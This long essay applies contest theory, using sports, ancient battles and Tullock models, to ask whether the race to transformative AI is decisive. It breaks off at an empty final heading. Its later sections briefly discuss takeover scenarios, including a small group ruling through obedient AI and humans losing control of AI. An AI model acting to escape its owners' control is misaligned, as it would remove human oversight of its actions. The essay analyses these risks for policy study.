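No club has ever won three Super Bowls in a row. The draft could explain this, but so could the league's sharing of television income, its limits on what clubs spend on players, or its use of single play-off games, where luck matters a lot, to decide the title. The draft doesn't prevent dominance. The New England Patriots won their division every year from 2009 to 2019, while usually choosing near the end of the first round. A high pick helps only a club that chooses well and develops the player it gets.

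A draft can also make losing attractive. Once a team has no chance of reaching the play-offs, winning another game brings it almost no prize and may leave it with a worse pick, in which case its stakes are negative. In the early 1980s, the worst teams in the National Basketball Association's two conferences tossed a coin for the first pick. After suspicions that teams were losing on purpose, the league introduced a lottery in 1985 among all the teams that had missed the play-offs. In 2019 it cut the worst team's chance of the first pick from 25 to 14 per cent, the same as the next two teams. Both changes gave teams less reason to lose, but also helped the worst team less.

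Formula 1 partly resets its contest by allowing more successful teams less wind-tunnel time and computer simulation, under limits separate from the cost cap. Under the scale that took effect in 2022, the top team received 70 per cent of a standard allowance, the second 75 per cent, and so on up to 115 per cent for the tenth. The FIA also updated the order midway through each season. Teams have little reason to lose on purpose, because dropping one place brings only slightly more testing and costs a lot of prize money.

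The results so far are mixed. Red Bull won the teams' title in 2022 and so had the smallest testing allowance for 2023. A penalty for breaking the cost cap cut that allowance further, from 70 to 63 per cent, but Red Bull still won 21 of the 22 races that year. In 2024 the title went to McLaren, which had finished fifth in 2022. McLaren could test more than Red Bull while catching up, but it won again in 2025 with the smallest allowance of any team.

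It's hard to tell how much the testing limits contributed to McLaren's rise, because the cost cap and new car designs arrived at about the same time. The limits also leave a leading team with most of what it has already learned. New technical rules can reset the competition much more, because they make much of that knowledge obsolete, but they may simply produce a new leader. When Formula 1 introduced new engines in 2014, Red Bull's run of four team titles ended and Mercedes began a run of eight.

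## Adjudicators and clear winners

In about 546 BC, Sparta and Argos agreed to settle a dispute over the border district of Thyrea with a fight between 300 men from each side. The winning side would keep the district. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920), the rest of both armies went home before the fight so that neither could step in if its own men were losing.

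By nightfall only three of the 600 men were alive. The two Argives thought they had won and ran home with the news. The one Spartan, Othryades, took the weapons of the Argive dead back to his camp and stayed at his post. When the armies returned the next day, both sides claimed victory, the Argives because more of their men had survived and the Spartans because the Argives had left the field. The argument led to a full battle, in which many on both sides died and Sparta won the land.

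An adjudicator can fix the rules beforehand, declare who won, and punish anyone who breaks the rules. Sparta and Argos agreed on the number of fighters, the prize and the removal of the armies, but not on what would count as winning, and they gave nobody the authority to decide who had won.

### Why a clear result ends the argument

Suppose the land is worth 100, and a battle would give each side an even chance of winning it but cause each side 60 in losses. Each side then expects a net loss of 10 from fighting, so neither wants a battle. But each wants to hold out if it expects the other to give way.

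After a clear result, both sides know who should give way, and each knows that the other knows it. A loser who holds out can't expect the winner to back down, and will struggle to find allies. If the result is ambiguous, each side can honestly believe that it won and that the other will concede.

A clear result is not enough to prevent a battle if the losses from fighting are small. If those losses are 30 instead of 60, each side expects a net gain of 20 from the battle. The loser of the first contest would then rather fight than accept even an undisputed defeat.

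The result also doesn't have to reflect merit, as Przeworski's coin toss illustrates. Sparta and Argos needed an agreed way to decide who had won a close fight, such as counting survivors at dawn.

A rule for breaking ties does not necessarily make rivals try harder. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) covers contests in which only the ratio of the two efforts matters, as in Tullock's model. When the rivals are equal, a little more effort doesn't change the chance of a tie, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect how hard they try. When they are unequal, an organiser gets the most effort by awarding every tie to the weaker side.

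### The price of an exact judge

A judge is exact if they are likely to pick whoever performed better. In Tullock's model, exactness is the exponent R on each side's effort, and two equal rivals each spend RV/4, where V is the prize (100 in the table). If R is 0, effort makes no difference and the contest is a coin toss. If R is 1, the contest is the ordinary lottery.

| Exactness of the judge (R) | Chance of winning for a contestant who spends twice as much | Each of two equal rivals spends | Each expects to gain |
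|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 0 |

A more exact judge makes both rivals try harder, but each still wins half the time.

When R is above 2, rivals vary their spending at random. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) shows that in a symmetric equilibrium, each rival chooses from infinitely many separate amounts, which cluster near zero. Spending an amount between two of these does worse, and Ewerhart calls such spending "halfhearted".

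In a Tullock contest, the exponent R measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. Konrad's *Strategy in Contests* (2007) explains that n equal rivals can settle on a fixed amount of effort only if R is at most n/(n − 1). This limit falls as the number of rivals grows, and for ten rivals it is about 1.1.

Judges can also make different kinds of error. A judge who decides correctly nine times in ten and otherwise tosses a coin lowers effort by only a tenth. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) discusses when one kind of error leads to more effort than another in every contest, whatever the number of players and prizes. This happens only if the first kind leaves contestants at least as tightly bunched as the second at every point in the ranking, so that a little extra effort overtakes at least as many rivals.

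The value of the extra effort depends on what it produces. A railway that wants a good engine gains from an exact judge, but two cities fighting over a border only lose more men by fighting harder.

A stronger side may refuse to settle a border by drawing lots. Suppose the disputed land is worth 100, and the stronger side would win a war for it 80 per cent of the time but lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to it, while a coin toss is worth only 50. It will accept a peaceful contest only if that contest is exact enough to give it at least 60 after what it spends on competing. An organiser who wants peace therefore has to take some account of strength, even though this makes both sides compete harder.

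### Pressure on the judge

When a person decides who won, influencing that person can be easier than performing better. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, nine judges gave the pairs figure skating title to the Russians Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze by five votes to four. Many spectators thought the Canadians, Jamie Salé and David Pelletier, had skated better.

The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then told officials that the head of her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians. The alleged deal would have brought the French ice dancers a Russian vote in return. She later withdrew this account, and he denied it. The International Skating Union suspended both of them for three years. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) calmed the dispute by giving the Canadians gold medals too and letting the Russians keep theirs, so the event no longer had a single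 winner.

A large panel makes each vote less valuable, but only if the judges act separately. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each judge is equally likely to vote for either pair. Buying a sole judge is worth 50, because it turns an even chance into a certain win. Buying one of nine is worth about 14, because that vote decides the result only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 27 per cent of the time. But if three of the nine vote as a bloc, the pair they back wins 89 per cent of the time.

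A clear difference in performance also protects the result. If each honest judge has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the better pair, buying one vote for the weaker pair raises its chance of winning by only about 4 percentage points. Bribery is therefore most effective in close contests, where outsiders will also find it hardest to prove.

The skating union replaced the old marks with a more detailed points system and stopped publishing which judge had given which mark. Secrecy made it harder for someone who had bought a vote to check how the judge had voted, but it also made it harder for the public to spot biased judges. The economist Eric Zitzewitz later found that skaters' advantage from having a compatriot on the panel had slightly increased. The union went back to naming the judges in 2016.

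### How sport makes rulings stick

In sport, several bodies share the work of adjudication. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) recognises one international federation for each sport, and that federation writes the rules and appoints the officials who declare the winners. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, maintains the list of banned substances and a code that sports bodies have to follow. National agencies and federations do much of the testing. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), in Lausanne, hears appeals, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court can overturn its decisions on narrow grounds.

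These bodies have no police force and enforce their rulings mainly by excluding athletes, which works because most athletes have nowhere else of comparable value to compete. An athlete who rejects a ruling from the only recognised federation in her sport gives up the world championships and the Olympics.

Suppose a runner expects 100 from the rest of her career, and a ban would reduce that to 60. If a rival league would pay her 50 to leave, she serves the ban and stays. If it would pay 70, she leaves. She would also leave for 50 if the ban reduced what she expects to 40.

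The same arrangement leaves open who checks the anti-doping bodies. In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. Chinese officials blamed contaminated food and cleared the swimmers, and WADA did not appeal. When the case became public in 2024, the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) accused WADA of failing to enforce its own code.

WADA and USADA still disagree about how to make testing independent. Frodyma reports in *WADA Discusses Need for Independent Testing at Major Events* (2026) that WADA wants to extend the system it prefers for the Olympics to world championships and other major events, and that USADA has criticised the idea.

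### Athletes who took the court to court

The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein was banned for two years in 2009 because of unusual blood values, although she had never failed a drug test. She lost at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) and in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, then complained to the European Court of Human Rights. She argued that sports organisations had too much influence over the choice of CAS's arbitrators, and that CAS had refused her a public hearing.

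In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights agreed with the speed skater Claudia Pechstein that she had had no real choice about arbitration, since refusing it would have meant giving up professional skating. The judges held by five votes to two that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) was independent enough, but found that it should have heard her case in public. They awarded her €8,000. CAS then changed its rules to make public hearings easier to get.

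The South African runner Caster Semenya challenged a rule that required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in certain women's events. She lost at CAS in 2019 and in the Swiss court in 2020, according to the sports law site Sportlegis (2025). In 2023 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated her rights to privacy, an effective remedy and freedom from discrimination.

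The court's Grand Chamber narrowed that victory in July 2025. By 13 votes to 4, it declared those three complaints inadmissible because they fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction, according to a press release from the European Court of Human Rights. But it found that Switzerland had denied her a fair hearing. PILA's *Grand Chamber Finds Switzerland Failed to Ensure Fair Hearing in Semenya Case* (2025) explains that the Swiss court had to examine CAS's decision with particular rigour because CAS's jurisdiction was mandatory and exclusive and serious personal rights were at stake. Instead, it had applied a very narrow test.

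The judgment did not change the testosterone rule, and Semenya's lawyers later said they would not take the case back to the Swiss court. Verfassungsblog's *The Finish Line of Caster Semenya's Judicial Marathon* calls the result an important vindication but notes that it came six years and two Olympics after she became ineligible. The €80,000 she received was small compared with the prize money and sponsorship she had lost. A review that takes six years may improve the treatment of later athletes, but it can't restore the seasons a runner missed at her peak.

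A third case gave courts outside Switzerland a larger role. In 2015 the Belgian football club Seraing agreed to give a Maltese company a financial interest in its players. FIFA, football's world federation, forbids such deals and temporarily banned the club from signing players. CAS upheld most of the penalty after reviewing in detail whether FIFA's rules complied with EU law (Sportlegis, 2025). The Swiss court let that decision stand, and Seraing continued its case in the Belgian courts.

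On 1 August 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that member states may not treat an award from the Court of Arbitration for Sport as final until one of their own courts has been able to check it against EU public policy. EAPIL's *Foreign Arbitral Awards Must Undergo a Second Look in the EU* (2025) adds that the ruling applies to sports disputes linked to economic activity within the EU.

The judges observed that federations generally impose arbitration on athletes and clubs, who do not freely accept it, according to Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals*. They did not reject compulsory arbitration itself. White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* says they accepted that it could serve legitimate aims, such as settling disputes uniformly.

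A CAS award is useful to a world federation because it applies everywhere. The ruling puts that uniformity at risk, since a Belgian court and a German one might now disagree about the same award. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and "Effective Judicial Review" in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the ruling invites courts to intervene outside the usual proceedings for cancelling or enforcing awards, and could disrupt the whole system of review.

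This concern is reasonable, but the ruling covers only EU public policy, which a referee's call on the pitch will seldom involve. The ruling mostly constrains the first and third jobs of an adjudicator, writing rules and punishing breaches, rather than declaring winners.

### Replacing a federation

The IOC suspended boxing's governing body, the International Boxing Association (IBA), in 2019 over its governance, finances, refereeing and ethics. The IOC organised the Olympic boxing tournaments in Tokyo and Paris without the IBA, and withdrew its recognition of the association in 2023. Several Western nations set up a rival federation, World Boxing, the same year.

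At first most national federations stayed with the IBA. ABC News' *Boxing might hear its last Olympic bell in Paris* reported in July 2024 that a majority were still loyal to the organization, which had funded many of them for years. World Boxing then had 37 members.

The IOC then warned that federations that stayed with the IBA would lose access to Olympic money, as SportsTravel's *Boxing Nears Spot on LA28 Program as IOC Recognizes World Boxing* describes. In February 2025 it provisionally recognised World Boxing, whose members already included the federations of 62 per cent of the boxers at the Paris Games, according to Sky Sports' *World Boxing given IOC recognition* (2025). The IOC also said that boxers could compete in Los Angeles in 2028 only if their federations had joined World Boxing before qualifying began, as RNZ (2025) reported.

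By November 2026, World Boxing had 123 full members and was preparing to admit dozens more, according to its notice *Votes and key decisions at World Boxing Congress 2026* (2026). Kommersant's *Федерация бокса России получила полноправное членство в World Boxing* (2026) reports that the federation of Russia, the home country of IBA president Umar Kremlev, soon became a full member.

The IBA is still active. It offered $3 million in prize money at a tournament in Istanbul that ended on 5 December 2026, according to *IBA President's Cup 2026 to launch IBA Elite in Istanbul* (2026). Its congress re-elected Kremlev in the same city, and Kommersant's *Умар Кремлев переизбран на пост главы Международной ассоциации бокса* (2026) notes that he was the only candidate.

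Federations may have moved for several reasons, including distrust of the IBA's judges. But that distrust was years old by 2024, when most federations were still loyal to the IBA. They most likely rushed to move later because they did not want their boxers to miss the Olympics. The IBA's prize money was not enough to make up for that.

### An arena with other rules

The Enhanced Games, first held in Las Vegas in May 2026, let athletes use performance-enhancing drugs. Athletes who dislike the anti-doping rules of other competitions can now compete there instead.

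The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev won a $1 million bonus at the Enhanced Games for swimming 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, faster than the official world record, as Muller reports in *Enhanced Games* (2026). He beat the record by 0.07 seconds in a suit that ordinary competitions ban. His was the only world-record time of the night, and three of the winners said they were clean, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken*.

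Nobody disputes the swim's time, but the sport's governing bodies don't count it as a record. A clear result can therefore decide nothing outside the arena where it happened.

World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, has responded by excluding people who take part in, support or endorse events that allow doping. A by-law described by Sport Resolutions makes them ineligible for its competitions and posts. The Enhanced Games sued for $800 million, arguing that World Aquatics, WADA and USA Swimming had illegally discouraged athletes from joining.

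A US judge dismissed the case in November 2025. According to Davis Polk's *Victory in World Aquatics antitrust litigation*, an account from the defence's lawyers, the judge found that the by-law did not prove a conspiracy, because it did not bind USA Swimming or anyone else, and that the Enhanced Games had not shown that World Aquatics controlled the market for elite swimmers or elite competitions. The Enhanced Games could have revised its claim but didn't. A person familiar with its plans told the Associated Press that it had been signing swimmers successfully and did not want to complicate its stock market listing, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

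World Aquatics did lose to another rival in January 2026, when a California jury found that it had organised an illegal boycott of the International Swimming League, a professional competition. The league had asked for $41 million in lost profits, and the jury awarded it $1, according to TRACE International's *Wavemakers* (2026).

Such cases are difficult because exclusion works best when athletes have no good alternative, and a federation can use the same power to prevent one from appearing. Banning athletes who compete in an event that allows doping protects the federation's own rules, but boycotting a league mainly because it competes for swimmers is harder to defend.

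### When contestants accept a ruling

Contestants will usually accept a ruling if they would be better off obeying it than leaving. An adjudicator can therefore improve compliance by keeping penalties moderate or by making its contest more valuable. Independence also improves compliance, because a contestant who expects future rulings to be biased has less to gain from staying.

Suppose a club's future in its league is worth 100 under a fair judge, a rival league would give it 50, and the club loses 40 if it stays and accepts the latest ruling. Staying is worth 60, so the club stays. If it believes the judge will favour other clubs and reduce its future to 80, staying is worth only 40 and it leaves. But if a higher court would correct three quarters of the harm from biased rulings, its future is worth 95, staying is worth 55, and the club stays. Review has to come quickly to have this effect,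 because a correction is worth nothing to a club that has already folded.

Semenya's position was much worse than the club's. The rule shut her out of her best events unless she took medication to lower her testosterone, so she had little to gain from staying in the sport on those terms, and she spent seven years fighting the rule. Exclusion is also a weak threat to an athlete who is about to retire, or to anyone in a contest held only once.

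The second battle for Thyrea had a clear winner, but the Argives, who had no league to stay in, still did not accept the loss. Herodotus says they shaved their heads and passed a law, with a curse attached, that forbade men to grow their hair and women to wear gold until they had the land back.

In 420 BC the Argives still claimed the land, which Sparta held. According to the historian Thucydides, they proposed during treaty talks that another city or a private person should judge the claim. Sparta had nothing to gain from a judge, so it refused. The Argives could get only a clause allowing either side to call for another battle like the first.

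## Whether the race to transformative AI is a one-shot decisive contest

Many people who build AI or advise governments about it think the losers of the race to transformative AI would have no chance of a rematch. Argos, by contrast, could still demand one 126 years after it lost Thyrea in about 546 BC.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a one-shot decisive race in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. He wrote that a project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead in technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. Bostrom thought that whether a project gained this advantage depended largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the transition took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish it before its nearest rival had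 begun. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it together.

The argument that the race is decisive has four steps:

1. One company or country is the first to build AI that can do most AI research.
2. That AI speeds up its owner's research and widens its lead.
3. The owner turns the lead into economic or military dominance.
4. Nobody can later reverse that dominance.

If any step fails, the race may still be expensive and dangerous, but the losers can recover. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent.

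### How far ahead the leader is

Unless two projects tie exactly, one of them will be the first to build AI that can do most AI research. Its head start could be anything from a day to several years.

The leading American companies have overtaken one another often. On LMArena, a public leaderboard where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, first place passed between Google, xAI and OpenAI several times in 2025. In November of that year xAI took it with Grok 4.1, and Google took it the next day with Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

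This turnover suggests that carry-over between rounds has been weak. In the earlier two-round example, a winner with a very large advantage won again 90 per cent of the time. If AI companies had gained that much from each win, first place would seldom have changed hands. But LMArena's voters reward answers they like, and they can like a model's answers even if the model isn't very useful for research.

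Chinese companies have stayed fairly close behind American ones. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model of similar ability four months later and let anyone download it. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put the American lead at several months or more.

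All these comparisons rely on models that outsiders can test, but companies do not release everything they build. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one the following January and releases it immediately. The releases are six months apart, although the models were finished a year apart. If the Chinese company holds its model back longer than the American one does, the gap between releases overstates the American lead.

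Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, and that the numbers come from people who profit from them. This is a little overstated, since outsiders can measure released models quite well. But a company with a large private lead could look much like its rivals in public.

### Whether AI research widens the lead

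Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research for anyone who reaches a certain threshold, and the follower reaches it seven months after the leader. During those seven months, the leader moves at the new speed and the follower at the old one, which could widen the leader's lead in research progress.

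| Speed of research after the threshold | Leader's gap if the follower arrives 7 months later | Leader's gap if the follower arrives 3 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 months of ordinary progress | 3 months |
| 3 times as fast | 21 months | 9 months |
| 10 times as fast | 70 months | 30 months |
| 100 times as fast | 58 years | 25 years |

The tenfold case, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, is not an extreme forecast. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it is likely if nobody agrees to slow down (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

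Once the follower also passes the threshold, it advances as fast as the leader and the gap stops growing. It then reaches each of the leader's milestones seven months after the leader did. A lead can therefore become enormous in capability while remaining seven months in time, and the leader has only those seven months to use it.

The gap keeps growing if the follower cannot speed up as much as the leader. If a shortage of chips holds the follower to five times the old speed while the leader moves at ten times, the follower falls behind by another five months of ordinary progress every month. Anthropic expects something like this, because better algorithms come from experiments that need chips, and AI that designs its own successors will make chips more valuable still. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, the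 leading American chip designer, in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon.

Yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far fewer chips. Anthropic says they do this by getting around export controls and by training their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic may be right, although it competes with these companies and wants stricter controls. If so, much of what the leader learns reaches its rivals, and its lead will last only if governments can prevent that.

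Amodei's evidence also fits a race that stays close. He writes that AI is starting to speed up AI research across the industry. If every leading company reaches the threshold within a few weeks of the others, even a tenfold speed-up leaves them less than a year of ordinary progress apart.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that people disagree about whether rivals will imitate breakthroughs quickly or find catching up ever slower and more expensive. The case for a widening lead is stronger between the United States and China, whose access to chips differs greatly, than between American companies that buy similar chips and hire from one another.

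### Whether a lead brings dominance

A leader with much better AI could use it to invent other things. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, described how this might happen in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's analysis, the leading country gains a decisive technological and military advantage by default, and the race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender.

Supporters of this view can point to specific weapons. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Rendall and colleagues report others' worries that AI might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

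Software attacks need even less equipment. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can find software weaknesses and combine them into an attack without human help. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one did, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

Bauschard, who teaches debate and writes about AI in education, objects that these arguments leave out most of what a country needs to win a war. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers before it can field a fleet of drones. He also asks which capabilities the leader is ahead in, by how much and for how long. For example, China might have AI in more factories while the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem.

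*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the path to victory into stages, any of which can fail. A country has to develop AI, deploy it, and gain a specific competitive advantage from it. Finally, the country needs a *theory of victory*, an account of how that advantage leads to winning despite an adversary's efforts to prevent it.

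Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage and argues that AI could be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive, depending on how people use it. In noughts and crosses, for example, superintelligence gives a negligible advantage, because even a superintelligent player can only draw against a child who knows the right moves. Greater skill can help much more in a contest to find flaws in badly written software.

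Of the theories of victory, only dominance requires an AI lead large enough to overpower the other side. *Dominance* means the stronger side imposes its will and the weaker side can do little about it. Lohn says this has been the main American approach to AI. *Denial* means stopping an adversary from reaching its goals, as export controls on chips are supposed to do. *Cooperation* means looking for arrangements that benefit both sides, such as spreading the supply chain across partners. Lohn expects AI to bring some decisive advantages, but he thinks bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit their number, and that the lead may be too small and brief to provide many.

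Nuclear weapons are the hardest countermeasure to overcome. If technological progress speeds up tenfold, a seven-month lead is worth nearly six years of ordinary progress. A country with weapons six years out of date is far from helpless, and the United States still relies on a type of nuclear missile it first deployed in 1970. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A hundredfold speed-up would be harder to dismiss, because the same lead would leave a country 58 years behind, and it might not recognise the methods used against it.

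History also gives some reason to doubt that inventing a technology first brings lasting power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen mainly by spreading new technologies through their economies. Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to America's many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another. In the New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I. “Race”*, Che (2026) likewise argues that the first to innovate rarely wins.

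This comparison works best if AI resembles electricity more than a specific weapon, as Horowitz (2018) thought it did in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Armies, too, would have to adapt. In a study of AI and warfare for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) found that the US military might need to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI.

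Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them. AI that could redesign a factory and train the staff might remove much of that delay, so Ding's evidence is a good guide to AI that helps engineers but a weaker guide to AI that replaces them. Even so, when the loser has nuclear weapons, the weakest part of the argument for a decisive race seems to be the claim that a lead would bring dominance.

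### Whether anyone could reverse it

Past empires depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit on authoritarian rule by automating surveillance and repression. *AI 2027* describes a small group using obedient AI to stay in power without having to answer to the law, the public or its former allies. A ruler in that position could also prevent anyone else from building competing AI, so the losers would have no later chance to compete.

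The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is an encouraging precedent. The United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, although some Americans wanted to use the monopoly to do so. Spies inside the American programme shortened the Soviet effort, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make an AI lead short-lived too.

But the United States could only threaten destruction with the bomb. It would have had to kill a great many people to keep its monopoly, and it had few bombs at first. A country with superintelligent AI might be able to shut down a rival's computers with little bloodshed. As in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, removing a rival is more tempting when victory destroys less.

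Dominance over companies also differs from dominance over countries. If one American company pulls far ahead of the others, the government can still regulate it or break it up. Its rivals' loss is permanent only if the company becomes too powerful for the government to control, or if the government decides to protect its lead.

The leader might also fail to control the AI. Bauschard notes that Amodei warns about AI escaping human control, but that when he discusses China, he assumes the same systems will obey their governments. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances, there is less reason to expect that its owner can direct it. Rendall and colleagues think racing makes loss of control more likely by taking time and resources away from safety research.

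A race that ended with humans losing control of AI would happen only once and nobody could reverse it, but no human would win. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recalls the group's prediction that racing would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. If one country's victory would permanently subdue the other, each has a strong reason to finish first. But if the first to finish would probably lose control, both countries face the same disaster whichever of them gets there, and finishing first is worth much less.

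### No finish line and no referee

There is no agreed goal for the race to transformative AI. One common candidate is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a capable person. Rendall and colleagues cite two AI researchers who argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. In a survey of 2,778 experts that year, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The disagreement is partly about the speed of progress and partly about what counts as reaching the goal.

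Governments have not made the terms any clearer. The White House now calls AI in general "superintelligence", as Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. The word once described a distant threshold, but this broader meaning also includes the chatbots people already use.

The contestants may be pursuing different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to limits on their industry and the priorities of the government in Beijing. Anthropic names four fronts: how capable the models are, how widely a country uses them at home, how widely it sells them abroad, and how stable it stays while its economy changes. A country could lead on one front and trail on another. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, and says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side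 has conclusively won.

The closest thing to a referee was a panel set up for a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had a right to a share of OpenAI's revenue and to some of its research. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft's revenue share would last until an independent expert panel verified a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board could decide this alone. The Information reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement between the companies defined AGI as a system able to earn at least $100 billion in profit.

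The panel made sense because neither company could be a neutral judge. Under the announced terms, OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. But the companies did not publish a test for AGI when they announced the deal, and a verdict would bind only the two of them. It would mainly settle what they owed each other, not who had won the race. Google and DeepSeek had no reason to accept the verdict, and the deal did not require anyone to stop building more powerful AI afterwards.

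The race can be decisive without a referee, just as Rome's victory over Carthage was. But the lack of a referee makes the race harder to stop, because no event clearly marks its end. A company that has fallen behind can hope that the real threshold is still ahead, and the leader can worry that a rival has secretly passed it.

Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise. Two countries could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

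### Racing on belief alone

Contestants act on the stakes they expect, so a race can be fierce even if nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Suppose two companies compete to lead the AI market. Leading it is worth 100 to either company, but a decisive victory would be worth 1,000. If both think there is a 40 per cent chance that the race is decisive, each values winning at 460 and spends 115 in Tullock's model. If the race turns out to be ordinary, they have spent 230 between them on a prize of 100, rather than the 50 they would have spent had they known.

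If only one of them believes it, the believer spends about 67 and the sceptic about 15. The sceptic would spend 25 against another sceptic, but it spends less here because its chance of winning has fallen to 18 per cent.

But the sceptic may fear that the believer, after winning, would use its lead to shut the sceptic out of the industry. If the sceptic expects to lose 200 that way, its stakes rise from 100 to 300. It now spends about 72, and the believer about 110. Each side can then see the other's preparations as proof that the race is decisive.

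The United States went through something similar with missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it was also far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers that could reach the United States. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The mistaken belief probably wasn't the only reason, since the build-up continued after the evidence changed, but it had made a large programme much easier to justify.

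Liu and Widder compare Sputnik with the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025. Within days of the release, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". A January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI referred in passing to "the AI arms race", and Singh points out that it treated the race as a settled fact. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

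It is less clear that China believes this. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a race for lasting dominance. China's public conduct is only moderate evidence, because a secret programme would look the same from outside. But if the belief in a race is mainly American, American policy may create a real one.

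Believing that the race is decisive also affects which risks people accept. A government that expects defeat to be permanent may tolerate a serious chance of losing control of its AI, just as some people during the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communist rule. Formal models of this choice, and experiments based on them, examine how much safety a contestant will give up.

The belief that the race is decisive can even lead a country to attack before the race is over. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China thought American companies were close to AGI, it might disrupt American AI work or act against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over something as abstract as a future AI, but they think clear signs of rapid self-improvement could change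 this. An attack would make sense to a government that believed its chance to act was about to disappear, even if that belief was wrong.

### Keeping options open

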